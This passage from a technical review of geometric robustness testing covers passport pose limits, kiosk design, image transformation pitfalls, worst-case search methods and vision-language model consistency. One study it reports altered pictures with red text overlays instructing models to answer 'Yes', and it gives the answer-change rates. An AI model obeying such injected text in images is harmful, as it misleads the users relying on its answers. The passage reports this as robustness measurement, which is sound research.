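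| Strangers to the faces, different-person pairs | 84% | 92% |
| Classmates, all pairs | 99% | 97% |

In verification terms, the change of distance raised the strangers' false non-match rate from 3% to 31% and lowered their false match rate from 16% to 8%. The pictures looked less alike, so people answered "different" more often, whether or not the pictures showed the same person. A study that used only different-person pairs would have placed this change of distance well inside the range people tolerate.

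How well people recognize unfamiliar faces is a better comparison for a verification system than how well they recognize familiar ones. A classmate has seen the same face from many angles and distances, but the system usually has one passport photograph. Tolerance measured on celebrity faces is therefore weak evidence about what a system should tolerate. Hole and colleagues' results with faces stretched to twice their height, for example, don't show that anyone could match a stranger's stretched face to a passport photograph.

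The design in *Facing distortion* (Cui and Bex, 2025) avoids much of this problem. Eight people looked at an undistorted face and picked the matching one from four distorted faces, with no time limit. The software adjusted the amount of distortion according to their answers. Their tolerance depended on whether the distortion was coarse or fine, and this pattern differed between upright and upside-down faces. These distortions moved small parts of the face in different directions, but the same procedure would work for rotation or camera distance. Setting a limit for a public system would require many more than eight people.

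### What a passport photograph allows

Face image standards base the limit on how a photograph should be taken. They describe head pose by three angles: yaw (a turn to the left or right), pitch (a nod up or down) and roll (a tilt towards one shoulder). Roll is an in-plane rotation, while yaw and pitch are out-of-plane.

The slides *Face Quality @ Idemia*, by Stéphane Gentric, chief AI scientist at the face recognition company Idemia, give the required pose limits as ±5° for yaw and pitch and ±8° for roll. A working paper by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO, 2007), which compared passport photographs with the older standard ISO/IEC 19794-5, gives ±5° for all three. A requirement that copies a pose limit should therefore name the edition it comes from.

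The current description of a passport portrait is in Annex D.1 of ISO/IEC 39794-5:2019. *OFIQ*, a set of answers from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border databases, explains that people often call the annex's contents the ICAO requirements. A newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 29794-5, defines how software should measure a picture's quality, including head pose, but sets no pass mark. The figures of 5° and 8° therefore belong to the portrait description, and a picture cannot fail ISO/IEC 29794-5 by exceeding them.

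OFIQ, or Open Source Face Image Quality, is the free software that implements these measurements. It gives each picture an overall quality score from 0 to 100, along with separate scores for components such as pose and expression, which a booth can use to tell people what to correct (*Face Image Quality Assessment* gives an overview). According to eu-LISA, it serves three uses:

- taking a reference photograph for an identity document, which may have to last ten years and be clear enough for a person to examine
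- enrolling someone in a database for later recognition
- taking a live picture for immediate comparison with a stored one

The passport limits apply to the first of these. A border kiosk picture is an example of the third, so the kiosk's operator has to choose a threshold. eu-LISA expects a separate technical report, ISO/IEC 25722, to recommend values for each use.

Even for passports, the written limit is stricter than the one that software enforces. Four countries that issued large numbers of electronic passports told ICAO in 2007 that the available software could not confirm pose to within 5°. Gentric reports that people judge yaw and pitch very imprecisely from a single picture, so there are no reliable values to check the software against. Idemia's program therefore rejects pictures only beyond 10.3° of yaw or 15° of pitch, limits chosen so that few existing documents would fail. A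 portrait with 9° of yaw passes this check even though it breaks the written rule. The program can apply a stricter limit of 8° to roll because the positions of the two eyes give that angle precisely.

The final draft of the 2025 standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric sample quality — Part 5* (2024), has an annex listing quality requirements for which it has no measure. They include lens distortion, camera distance and pixel aspect ratio (the ratio of each pixel's height to its width). Stretching a face to twice its height violates the aspect ratio requirement. A quality check that relies only on the standard's measures could therefore miss both this stretch and the change of camera distance that confused strangers.

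### How often a movement occurs

Measuring pictures from real use gives a limit that fits the people and cameras involved. Gentric measured 3.5 million pairs of pictures from various countries. Each pair had a document photograph and a live picture taken by one of several kinds of capture system.

| Head pose | Document photographs | Live pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw beyond 10.3° | 0.10% | 6.2% |
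| Pitch beyond 15° | 0.13% | 2.7% |
| Roll beyond 8° | 0.17% | 3.7% |

Live pictures exceeded the yaw limit about 64 times as often as document photographs. Between 6.2% and 12.6% of live pictures exceeded at least one limit, depending on how many exceeded more than one. A test that used only passport-like poses would leave out a sizeable share of the people who use face verification systems.

These figures come from mixed equipment and don't describe any particular kiosk. Some capture systems may have discarded bad frames before saving a picture, which would make large angles look rarer than they are. An operator can get better figures by photographing travellers at the actual site. If 299 different, randomly chosen travellers all stay within a proposed limit, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all travellers exceed it, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

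However, a movement's frequency is a poor guide to the harm of leaving it out. If 1% of travellers look up at the camera from a wheelchair, a limit that covers only the other 99% will fail the same people on every trip. An attacker can also pick an angle that honest travellers rarely produce. An operator may therefore have to include some rare movements in the range or provide another way through the border.

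### Limits that fade gradually

All three methods end in a sharp line, but a traveller's face does not become unrecognisable between 10° and 11°. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2022) build a gradual limit into training in *Soft Augmentation for Image Classification*. In ordinary data augmentation, an altered copy of a picture keeps its full label, however much of the picture is missing. In soft augmentation, the model learns to be less confident as the alteration grows. For a crop, or a shift that pushes part of the picture out of view, the target confidence is:

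p = 1 − (1 − p_min)(1 − v)^k

Here v is the share of the picture that remains visible, p_min is the confidence of a pure guess, and k controls the shape of the curve. With 100 classes, p_min is 0.01. If k is 2, the target is 0.96 when 80% of the picture is visible, 0.75 when half is visible and 0.37 when only 20% is. The target barely drops for slight crops and approaches p_min for severe ones.

Liu and colleagues found that softer targets let them use stronger augmentation. Combined with existing methods, the technique doubled the accuracy gain from augmentation and halved the calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

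A heavy crop removes evidence, which is an argument for lower confidence. That argument is weaker for a plain rotation, which removes almost nothing except at the corners. Yaw is more like a crop because it hides part of the face.

A verification system has to accept or reject each pair of images, so a gradual limit should be set through the error rate it is allowed. An operator might allow a false non-match rate of 1% up to 10° of yaw and 5% between 10° and 20°, with no requirement on that rate beyond 20°. The false match rate should stay equally low at every angle, or an impostor could improve their chance of being accepted by turning their head.

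### A range for a border kiosk

Suppose a kiosk compares a live picture with a passport photograph. Its camera is fixed 1.60 metres above the floor, and travellers stand about 0.8 metres away. The picture is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high and covers 60 degrees horizontally, so at that distance it shows an area about 0.92 metres wide.

| Movement in the live picture | Range in which the decision must stay fixed | Reason |
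|---|---|---|
| Yaw | ±10° | A traveller who stands 14 cm to one side and looks straight ahead has a yaw of 10° from the camera's position. About 94% of Gentric's live pictures were within 10.3°. |
| Pitch | ±15° | Eye heights from 1.40 to 1.80 metres give up to 14°. About 97% of live pictures were within 15°. |
| Roll | ±8° | About 96% of live pictures were within 8°, and nothing about the kiosk makes people tilt their heads. |
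| Shift | 15% of the width, 12% of the height | The same 14 cm to the side, and 20 cm up or down. |
| Distance | 0.6 to 1.0 metres, so the face looks up to 33% larger or 20% smaller | At 1.0 metre the eyes are about 59 pixels apart, and Gentric found no strong link with accuracy above 45. The near limit is almost twice the 0.32 metres that misled strangers. |
| Stretch and shear | None | A fixed camera with square pixels produces neither, so either one points to a software fault. |

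The near limit for distance is the least certain number, because Noyes and Jenkins tested nothing between 0.32 and 2.70 metres. The operator should check it with real photographs taken at 0.6 metres, since enlarging a picture does not reproduce the way a close camera makes a face bulge. The stretch limit in the last row needs an automatic check of the image dimensions, because staff are unlikely to notice a 5% stretch on a screen. People restoring a face's proportions were wrong by 8% or more on average.

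The angles are measured from a frontal face, so the chaining argument does not apply. But the passport photograph may not be exactly frontal. If it has 5° of yaw to the left and the live picture has 10° to the right, the two differ by 15°. The test set should therefore include passport photographs at their own limits as well as perfectly frontal ones.

Few travellers will reach the limits for yaw, pitch and roll all at once, but a search for the worst case is likely to look there. The operator can exclude that corner with one more condition:

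(yaw/10)² + (pitch/15)² + (roll/8)² ≤ 2

Any two angles can then be at their limits together if the third is zero.

If a picture falls outside the range, the kiosk should ask for another. A tall traveller standing 0.6 metres from the camera has a pitch of about 18°, and asking them to step back solves the problem. Stepping back does not help a child or a wheelchair user whose eyes are 1.10 metres above the floor. From 0.8 metres away, their pitch is about 32° when they look straight ahead, and even if they look up at the lens, their face is half a metre below the centre of the picture. They need a camera that moves down or a staffed desk.

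## Generating transformed images and searching for the worst one

A kiosk that must tolerate 8° of roll has to give the same decision at every angle up to 8°, combined with every shift and change of distance in its range. Testers can't try every combination, so they have to choose which ones to test. They also have to generate the transformed images without adding blur, borders or other artifacts that could change the decision by themselves. Either step can change the same model's measured accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

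### Interpolation

Rotation software usually works backwards: for each pixel of the new picture, it finds the matching point (u, v) of the old one, which normally lies between pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, which keeps edges sharp but makes them jagged. Bilinear interpolation, the weighted average mentioned earlier, uses the four pixels around the point:

new value = Σ x(m, n) · (1 − |u − m|) · (1 − |v − n|)

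The sum covers the four pixels, where (m, n) is a pixel's position and x(m, n) is its value. Bicubic interpolation uses sixteen pixels and keeps more detail.

Averaging removes fine detail. If the earlier picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted by one whole pixel, no interpolation is needed and the stripes stay sharp. After a shift of half a pixel, every new pixel lies midway between a black one and a white one, so bilinear interpolation turns the whole picture grey. If a model then changed its answer, the cause could be the lost pattern rather than the movement. In photographs, hair, fabric and small print lose some contrast in the same way.

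The choice of interpolation method can change a test result considerably. For photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports differences of more than 15% in worst-case accuracy between methods. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) found that networks trained to resist rotations computed with bilinear interpolation remained very vulnerable to those computed with nearest-neighbour interpolation. Each interpolation also blurs the image further, so it is best to combine all the movements, including any resizing, into a single transformation and apply it once.

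JPEG compression leaves another trace, a faint grid of 8-by-8-pixel blocks that turns with the picture when software rotates it. A photograph taken with a tilted camera would have an upright grid. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, found that some networks trained to estimate a photograph's rotation learned to use this grid instead of the scene. Woehrer suppressed the trace by saving every rotated picture as a new JPEG and picking the interpolation method at random. An ordinary classifier may not respond to the grid at all, but saving the rotated pictures again is an easy precaution, as long as the tester does the same to the originals.

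### Borders and cropping

Rotating a picture leaves empty corners, and shifting it leaves an empty strip at the edge. Software can fill these areas with black or with a mirror image of the nearby content, or it can crop them off.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the effect of border filling by training CIFAR-10 networks on randomly rotated and shifted copies, then searching for the worst rotation and shift of each test picture. A network trained with black borders had 60% accuracy when the test pictures also had black borders, but only 41% when they had mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored borders had 54% accuracy on mirrored borders and 41% on black ones. Part of the accuracy loss in a rotation test can therefore come from an unfamiliar border.

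Mirrored borders look more natural than black ones. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) uses them when rotating aerial photographs of runways. But mirroring can duplicate whatever lies near the edge, such as half a face.

Changes in a network's answers can also be wrongly attributed to a border when they have another cause, such as shrinking the photograph. In one test, Azulay and Weiss cut a square out of each photograph, resized it to fit the network and shifted the square by one pixel. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of 224 by 224 pixels and shifted it there by one pixel. Across three networks, the answers changed for 6% to 7% of the cut-out squares and 18% to 20% of the pictures on black.

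Azulay and Weiss attribute the difference to size, because the training pictures rarely contained objects so small. When they enlarged the embedded pictures, failures fell from about 30% to about 10% in the more modern networks they tested. The black border shrank at the same time, so this comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of the border. Their results for cut-out squares, which have no border, are more convincing. The networks' answers still changed nearly 30% of the time for the squares that least resembled the training pictures.

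Cropping avoids borders altogether. After an n × n picture turns by an angle θ, the largest upright square that fits inside it has side

s = n / (cos θ + sin θ)

An upright square of side s spans s(cos θ + sin θ) when measured along the edges of a picture rotated by θ. The largest upright square crop that fits inside a rotated square picture therefore keeps 85% of the picture's area at 5°, 75% at 10° and 54% at 30°.

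Taking the largest possible crop at each angle also changes the scale. At 30°, a picture 224 pixels wide leaves a crop of 164 pixels, and enlarging it back to 224 makes everything in it 37% bigger. A model may then fail because of the enlargement rather than the rotation. Starting from a larger picture and cutting out the same size at every angle, including zero, avoids this. For a crop s pixels wide and shifts of up to d pixels either way, the source must be at least (s + 2d)(cos θ + sin θ) pixels wide, where θ is the largest angle in the test (up to 45°). A crop of 224 pixels with shifts of 10 pixels and rotations of 5° needs a source 265 pixels wide.

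### Cyclic and realistic shifts

In a cyclic shift, the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. This is convenient for testing because the picture keeps all its pixels and needs no border, but cameras don't produce such shifts. In a realistic shift, as when a camera turns slightly to one side, part of the scene leaves the view and a new part enters.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, made realistic shifts from stored photographs by resizing each one to 256 by 256 pixels and moving a 224 by 224 window across it. Moving the window one pixel to the right removes a column of pixels on the left and adds a new one on the right. The window has 33 possible positions along each axis, or 1,089 in all. They used only photographs whose main object stays inside every window, so that a changed answer could not come from cutting the object off.

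A model that passes a test with cyclic shifts can still fail one with realistic shifts. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) presents a design that gave the same answer after every cyclic shift, but warns that shifts made by cropping can break this property because the pixels at the border change. Shifman and Weiss tested a later network whose label also never changes under cyclic shifts. A realistic shift of one pixel could change its label for 2.7% of the pictures, and shifts of up to nine pixels could change it for 12.3%.

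### Checking the test pictures

Before attributing a changed answer to movement, a tester can run some controls:

- Pass the untransformed picture through the same resampling code, with an angle and shift of zero. If the answer changes, the cause is the resizing, cropping or saving.
- Rotate the picture and then rotate it back. With zero movement, bilinear interpolation returns the original pixels, so the previous control can't detect blur, but this one can. *The Geneva Reduction and Analysis Pipeline for High-contrast Imaging of planetary Companions* (2015), which describes a program for astronomers, did this with a turn of 11.3° and subtracted the original. The difference showed that interpolation had filtered out fine detail. Two rotations usually blur a picture more than one, so if the model's answer survives both, blur is unlikely to explain a failure after one.
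- Keep the picture upright, but give it the same crop or black corners as the rotated copy.
- Repeat part of the test with another interpolation method.
- Photograph a few scenes with a camera that really is tilted, and compare the results with those from software.

### Consistency and worst-case robustness

Write R for the range of movements, t for one movement in it and T_t(x) for the moved picture. The two main measures of robustness are:

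Consistency = average over x and t of 1[f(T_t(x)) = f(x)]

Worst-case robustness = average over x of the minimum, over all t in R, of 1[f(T_t(x)) = f(x)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. For worst-case robustness, a picture counts only if the model's answer stays the same under every movement in the range.

Suppose a tester applies 100 movements to each of 100 pictures, and 100 of the 10,000 answers change. Consistency is 99%. Worst-case robustness is also 99% if all the changes belong to one picture, but it is zero if every picture has one change.

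Papers don't all calculate consistency with the same formula. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) compares two random shifts of a picture with each other rather than with the original. If 90% of a picture's shifts give the original label and the rest all give one other label, its consistency is 90% by the formula above but 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by this one.

A classifier that gives every image the same label would score 100% on all these measures. Replacing f(x) in the formulas with the correct label, y, prevents this. The formulas then give the accuracy under random movement and the worst-case accuracy, which Engstrom and colleagues measured.

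### Random, grid and gradient search

The tester has to search for the transformation of each image that causes the model to perform worst. If the search misses a failure, the model looks more robust than it is, so the measured worst-case accuracy is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

Random sampling is the simplest method and needs only the model's answers. One random movement per picture is enough to estimate consistency over a large set of pictures, but it will miss most rare failures. Worst-of-k tries k random movements on each picture and keeps the worst result. If the model fails on a share q of the range for a given picture, all k tries miss the failures with probability (1 − q)^k. With ten tries, this probability is 11% if failures fill a fifth of the range and 90% if they fill a hundredth.

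A full grid tries every combination of evenly spaced values. It needs only the model's outputs, but it can miss failures between the grid points. The number of tries multiplies with each added type of transformation. With 31 values each for rotation, scaling, shear and two directions of shift, a full grid would need more than 28 million tries per picture.

Gradient ascent needs the model's internal weights. It starts from a random movement and calculates how a slight change in the angle or shift would affect the loss, which measures how badly the model scores the correct label. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this without leaving the range:

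t ← t + η ∇ₜ L(f(T_t(x)), y)

Here L is the loss, ∇ₜ L is its gradient with respect to the movement, and η is the step size. Attacks on pixel values often work this way. The search can get stuck on a local peak, where every small step lowers the loss even though a different movement would give a much higher one.

### The experiments of Engstrom and colleagues

Engstrom and colleagues compared these methods on networks of the 2010s, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width, which is 3 pixels for the small MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures and 24 for ImageNet. Their grid combined five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 rotations, for a total of 775 settings. The gradient search took 200 steps. The table gives the accuracy of the standard networks.

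| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99% | 93% | 76% |
| One random movement | 94% | 61% | 63% |
| Gradient search | 80% | 63% | 63% |
| Worst of 10 random movements | 73% | 20% | 48% |
| Full grid | 26% | 3% | 31% |

Ten random movements found more failures than 200 gradient steps on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search found slightly fewer failures than a single random movement.

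The failures on ImageNet also clustered in certain pictures. If each random transformation had independently caused an error 37% of the time, accuracy after ten tries would have been about 1%, but it was 48%. Most pictures had only a few transformations that fooled the network, which explains why the grid found so many failures that ten random tries missed. Rotations caused more errors than shifts, with accuracy falling to 45% on a grid of rotations alone and 60% on a grid of shifts alone.

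To find out why gradients failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift. The plots had many low peaks, and those for MNIST also had large flat areas where a gradient gives no direction. An attack on pixel values can usually find some way to keep increasing the loss because it can change thousands of numbers, whereas a rotation with a shift has only three. Interpolation probably adds to the problem. Each new pixel depends on four neighbouring old ones, so the gradient measures the effect of moving the content by less than a pixel and may carry no information about a failure 5° away.

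Theau and Ducoffe found the same weakness in gradient search when they tested a system that helps aircraft land. A network locates the corners of the runway, and a geometric calculation uses them to work out the aircraft's position. Gradient search often missed larger position errors that random sampling found.

Rotating and shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, but this lost content can't be the main cause of the failures Engstrom and colleagues found. They trained new networks on pictures placed on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole picture in view when it was moved. With the canvas, the standard ImageNet network scored 74% on unmoved pictures and 15% under the grid search, compared with 31% under the grid search without it. On CIFAR-10, the canvas raised worst-case accuracy only from 3% to 7%. The canvas may not fully explain the lower ImageNet figure, because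 the two networks were trained separately. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also reports similar results with and without a canvas, using small pictures.

### ManiFool

Kanbak and colleagues developed ManiFool to find the smallest movement that changes a model's answer, rather than any failure within a fixed range. It also uses gradients, so it needs the model's weights. It works as follows:

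1. Choose a rival label and calculate which change in pixel values would most quickly close the gap between its score and that of the current label.
2. Keep only the part of this change that the allowed movements can produce, since a rotation can't alter pixels independently.
3. Move the picture a little in that direction, and repeat until the label changes.
4. Do the same for the other likely labels, and keep the smallest movement.

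To compare a rotation with a shift, Kanbak and colleagues split each movement into small steps, add up the ℓ2 distances between successive images, and divide by the ℓ2 norm of the original image. Unlike the direct ℓ2 distance between the original and final images, this score keeps growing as an object moves farther. But Engstrom and colleagues point out that it is harder to interpret than an angle in degrees.

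On 1,000 MNIST digits, Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with the older Manitest, which is guaranteed to find the smallest movement on its grid. For shifts alone, ManiFool's average score was 9% higher (1.68 against 1.54), so it made the network look more robust. For shift, rotation and scaling together, the scores were almost equal, at 1.26 and 1.25, and ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per picture, compared with 29.5 for Manitest. Accuracy on simple digits doesn't guarantee accuracy on photographs, where the loss has more local peaks. Engstrom and colleagues say it is unclear how close ManiFool gets to the true worst case.

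### GeoRobust

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a tool that needs only the model's score for each label, not its gradients. GeoRobust assumes that the scores are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that they can't change faster than some fixed rate K as the picture moves. It tracks the margin, the correct label's score minus the highest rival score, which is negative when the model's answer is wrong.

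Suppose the range is ±30° of rotation and the margin at 0° is 4. A simplified search might go like this:

1. Divide the range into thirds and test the middle of each. The margin is 3 at −20° and 1 at 20°.
2. Find the steepest change so far. The margin fell from 4 to 1 over 20°, or by 0.15 per degree.
3. Estimate the lowest possible margin. The third around 20° extends 10° either way, so the margin there could fall to 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.5. The model may fail somewhere in it.
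4. Divide that third again and test at about 13° and 27°. If the margins are 1.6 and 1.2, the lowest is still the 1 at 20°. Its section now extends only 3.3° either way, so the estimated minimum is 1 − 0.15 × 3.3 = 0.5, and the picture counts as robust.

GeoRobust divides the sections that could contain the lowest margin for some value of K, so it does not require a value for K in advance. These sections always include one of the largest, so the search eventually explores every part of the range. It can test several sections at once on a graphics processor.

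The estimate in the last step can be wrong, because there may be a steeper change than any found so far. A narrow dip between 20° and 27° could go unnoticed. If the assumption about K holds, the search is certain to get as close to the worst movement as the tester wants with enough tries, but a search that stops early doesn't provide a guarantee over the whole range. The search also slows down with more kinds of movement. By Wang and colleagues' formula, halving the limit on the remaining error takes about twice as many rounds with one kind of movement and eight times as many with three.

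The assumption can fail when a system makes a choice partway through. In Theau and Ducoffe's landing system, a slight movement can make the detector switch from one candidate runway to another, and the estimated position then jumps, so they left shifts out of their test. For rotation and contrast, GeoRobust ruled out more than 80% of the search space within ten rounds.

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with other search methods on a ResNet50 that had 74% accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures. They allowed rotations of 20°, shifts of 22.4 pixels and scaling of 10%.

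| Search | Tries per picture | Seconds per picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 8,000 | 19.1 | 49% |
| Full grid | 100,000 | 251.3 | 46% |
| GeoRobust | about 1,300 | 4.5 | 46% |

GeoRobust matched the grid with about one-eightieth of the tries. However, its figure includes only pictures whose estimated minimum margin was above zero, while the other figures include every picture for which the search found no error. A cautious estimate can therefore lower GeoRobust's figure even when GeoRobust has found no additional failures.

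Wang and colleagues then tested 18 ImageNet networks over the same range and reported the two kinds of figure separately. These are five of them:

| Network | Original pictures | No error found | Estimated minimum above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64% | 11% | 9% |
| ResNet101 | 80% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 81% | 41% | 34% |
| Swin | 80% | 35% | 13% |
| BEiT, large version | 86% | 66% | 58% |

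For 22% of the pictures, the search found no error in Swin's answers but could not rule one out. Even the best of the 18 networks, the large BEiT, lost about 20 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust. The pattern has clear exceptions. For example, Swin did much worse than ResNet101 despite having almost twice as many parameters. The networks also differed in design and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

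### Moving pixels separately

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, let every pixel move by a different amount. For a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the search has to choose 178,802 numbers, two per pixel, instead of the three that describe a rotation and a shift. It needs the model's weights and looks for the set of displacements, F, that minimises

L_adv(x, F) + τ L_flow(F)

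L_adv is high while the model still scores another label above the attacker's target label. L_flow sums the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, and τ sets its weight. Shifting every pixel by the same amount adds nothing to L_flow, so the penalty limits uneven stretching but not the distance moved.

Gradients work well for adjusting this many numbers. Xiao and colleagues used them to make two CIFAR-10 networks output a label the researchers had chosen in about 99% of cases. The displacements were largest near the edges of objects. In a study, 93 people saw altered ImageNet pictures next to the originals for two seconds and chose the more realistic one in each pair. They picked the altered picture 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

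These pictures show what an attacker with full access could do, but tilting a phone or turning a camera does not move pixels in this way. A model that fails the attack may still tolerate a range of rotations and shifts, and one that withstands it may not, because the search favours small local changes. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) likewise concludes that such attacks mainly reveal local weaknesses. They can also miss some of these, since the problem has many local solutions. *Fast Geometrically-Perturbed Adversarial Faces* (2018) identifies computing cost as the method's critical limitation.

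### Common errors

The most serious error is to report a model as robust because a weak search found few failures. Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on rotated and shifted copies of images. Its accuracy was 66% on both the original pictures and those found by gradient search, so it seemed robust, but a grid search reduced its accuracy to 33%. A simple safeguard is to also test the same number of random transformations. If random sampling finds more failures than the sophisticated search, the latter isn't working.

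A grid can also be too coarse to find the worst transformation. For ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues used five shifts along each axis, spaced 12 pixels apart, although a one-pixel shift can change a model's answer. Their angles were 2° apart, and a 2° rotation moves the pixels at the sides of a 299-pixel image by more than five pixels. Keeping every step below about one pixel would require roughly 380,000 settings instead of 775. The true worst-case accuracy may therefore be lower than 31%. If a finer grid would take too much computation for the whole test set, a tester can halve the spacing for a sample of images and see whether the result changes.

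Reports sometimes present an average as if it were a worst case. Shifman and Weiss found that a ResNet50's label stayed the same after 92% of random shifts of up to nine pixels, but only 70% of the pictures kept their label after every such shift. A reader told only that the network is "92% robust" wouldn't know that a shift of nine pixels or less can change the label for three pictures in ten.

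## Testing classifiers, image encoders and vision-language models

A tester can easily see whether a shift changed a classifier's label. Embeddings and text answers are harder to compare, because an embedding nearly always changes slightly when the picture moves, and a vision-language model may word the same answer in two ways. The tester has to decide how large a difference counts as a change, and that decision can affect the result more than the choice of model.

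### Labels and embeddings

In 2024, before the current generation of models, Shifman and Weiss ran a label test and an embedding test on the same models, applying realistic shifts to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A photograph passed the label test if no one-pixel shift changed its label. For the embedding test, they searched about 1,300 photographs of the same class for the nearest neighbour, the one with the most similar embedding. A photograph passed if every one-pixel shift led to the same neighbour.

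| Model (2024 results) | Same label after every one-pixel shift | Same nearest neighbour after every one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 86% | 46% |
| OpenCLIP | 85% | 57% |
| DINOv2 | 93% | 62% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94% | 66% |
| AFC, designed to ignore cyclic shifts | 97% | 90% |

DINOv2 is an image encoder, and a simple classifier assigned the labels using its embeddings. The label changed for 7% of the photographs, and the nearest neighbour changed for 38%. With shifts of up to nine pixels, these figures rose to 16% and 73%.

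The measures differ because a label covers a large region of embeddings, while the nearest neighbour can depend on a tiny difference between two candidates. Suppose a photograph of a golf ball has a similarity of 0.912 to one stored picture and 0.910 to another. If a shift lowers only the first score by 0.003, the second picture becomes the nearest neighbour. The label is still "golf ball", because both pictures show one.

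The 62% figure therefore doesn't mean that 38% of the embeddings changed a lot. It also depends on the size of the collection. With 13 golf balls instead of 1,300, the best two candidates would usually be farther apart, so fewer shifts would swap them. A tester should search a collection like the one the finished product will use. For face verification, the change in the similarity score is more informative than either measure.

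Some encoders also produce a map with a separate embedding for each small patch of the picture. This map should be equivariant, so the tester has to undo the movement before comparing. *What DINO saw* (2026) transforms a picture, extracts the map, reverses the transformation on the map and uses the result to mark where objects are. Without the reversal, even a perfectly equivariant encoder would score badly. DINOv2's score, which measures overlap with the correct areas from 0 to 1, was 0.762 for untransformed pictures, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn.

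Some newer classifiers also change their labels when a picture is shifted. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that XCiT-Nano, a small network, kept its label after 84% of random cyclic shifts. Its accuracy fell from 70% on the original pictures to 51% under the worst whole-pixel shift.

### How often text answers change

In November 2025, Rosenfeld and colleagues published a large test of vision-language models. They used four collections of questions about pictures, including NaturalBench, whose 7,600 questions pair each query with two photographs that have different answers. They made 27 altered copies of each picture:

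- eight cyclic shifts, of 4 to 16 pixels to the left or right
- eight changes at the edges, which added 4 to 16 black pixels on every side or cropped off the same amount
- three reductions to 90% of the original size, two of them with a border that restored the original dimensions
- two rotations, by 30° in each direction, on a canvas large enough to keep the whole picture
- six overlays of red text, such as an instruction to answer "Yes"

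The models had to answer with yes or no, a letter, or a short phrase. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off random sampling so that a model would give the same answer to the same input. They compared each answer with the one for the unaltered picture, ignoring differences in capital letters, spaces and final full stops. The table gives the share of altered copies whose answer changed, then the share of pictures with at least one changed answer. Subtracting these from 100% gives consistency and worst-case robustness, respectively, over the movements tested.

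| Model (NaturalBench, November 2025) | Shifts | Padding and cropping | Rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6%, 17% | 7%, 17% | 8%, 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8%, 24% | 8%, 21% | 14%, 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4%, 11% | 4%, 11% | 7%, 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5%, 14% | 5%, 13% | 16%, 27% |
| InternVL | 5%, 14% | 5%, 14% | 12%, 21% |
| GPT-4o | 8%, 19% | 8%, 18% | 8%, 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7%, 17% | 7%, 17% | 8%, 16% |

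The two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were no more stable under shifts than most of the open ones. They answered questions about only the first 560 pictures, so small differences from the open models mean little. Both are also old now, and the GPT-4o version dates from May 2024.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures under shifts cluster on certain pictures. If each shift had an independent 6% chance of changing the answer, eight shifts would change at least one answer for 1 − 0.94⁸, or 39%, of the pictures, but they did so for only 17%. Across all pictures, the average was 8 × 0.06 = 0.48 changed answers, so the affected pictures averaged about 0.48/0.17, or nearly three, out of eight. A user who gets a wrong answer from such a picture may well get it again after moving the camera slightly.

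The effect also depends on the type of question. On SeedBench, another of the four collections, shifts affected 31% of the pictures with questions about counting or reading text, and 14% of those with questions about the overall scene. Rotations affected 26% of scanned documents for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 14% of SeedBench pictures.

Some of the rotation failures may come from a change in size. Turning a square picture by 30° without cropping it requires a canvas 37% wider. If the model then shrinks the canvas to its usual input size, everything in the picture becomes 27% smaller, which makes small print harder to read.

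The study's combined figures for all 27 changes, 93% for GPT-4o and 49% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, are poor measures of geometric robustness because they also include text overlays, which don't move anything. Overlays alone changed at least one answer for 92% of the pictures with GPT-4o and 41% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Stable answers are more often correct

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Of the answers that stayed the same under every visual change, 88% were correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues report in this analysis that 71% of answers stayed the same, but their main results imply 64%. Depending on which figure is right, the model answered between 56% and 62% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

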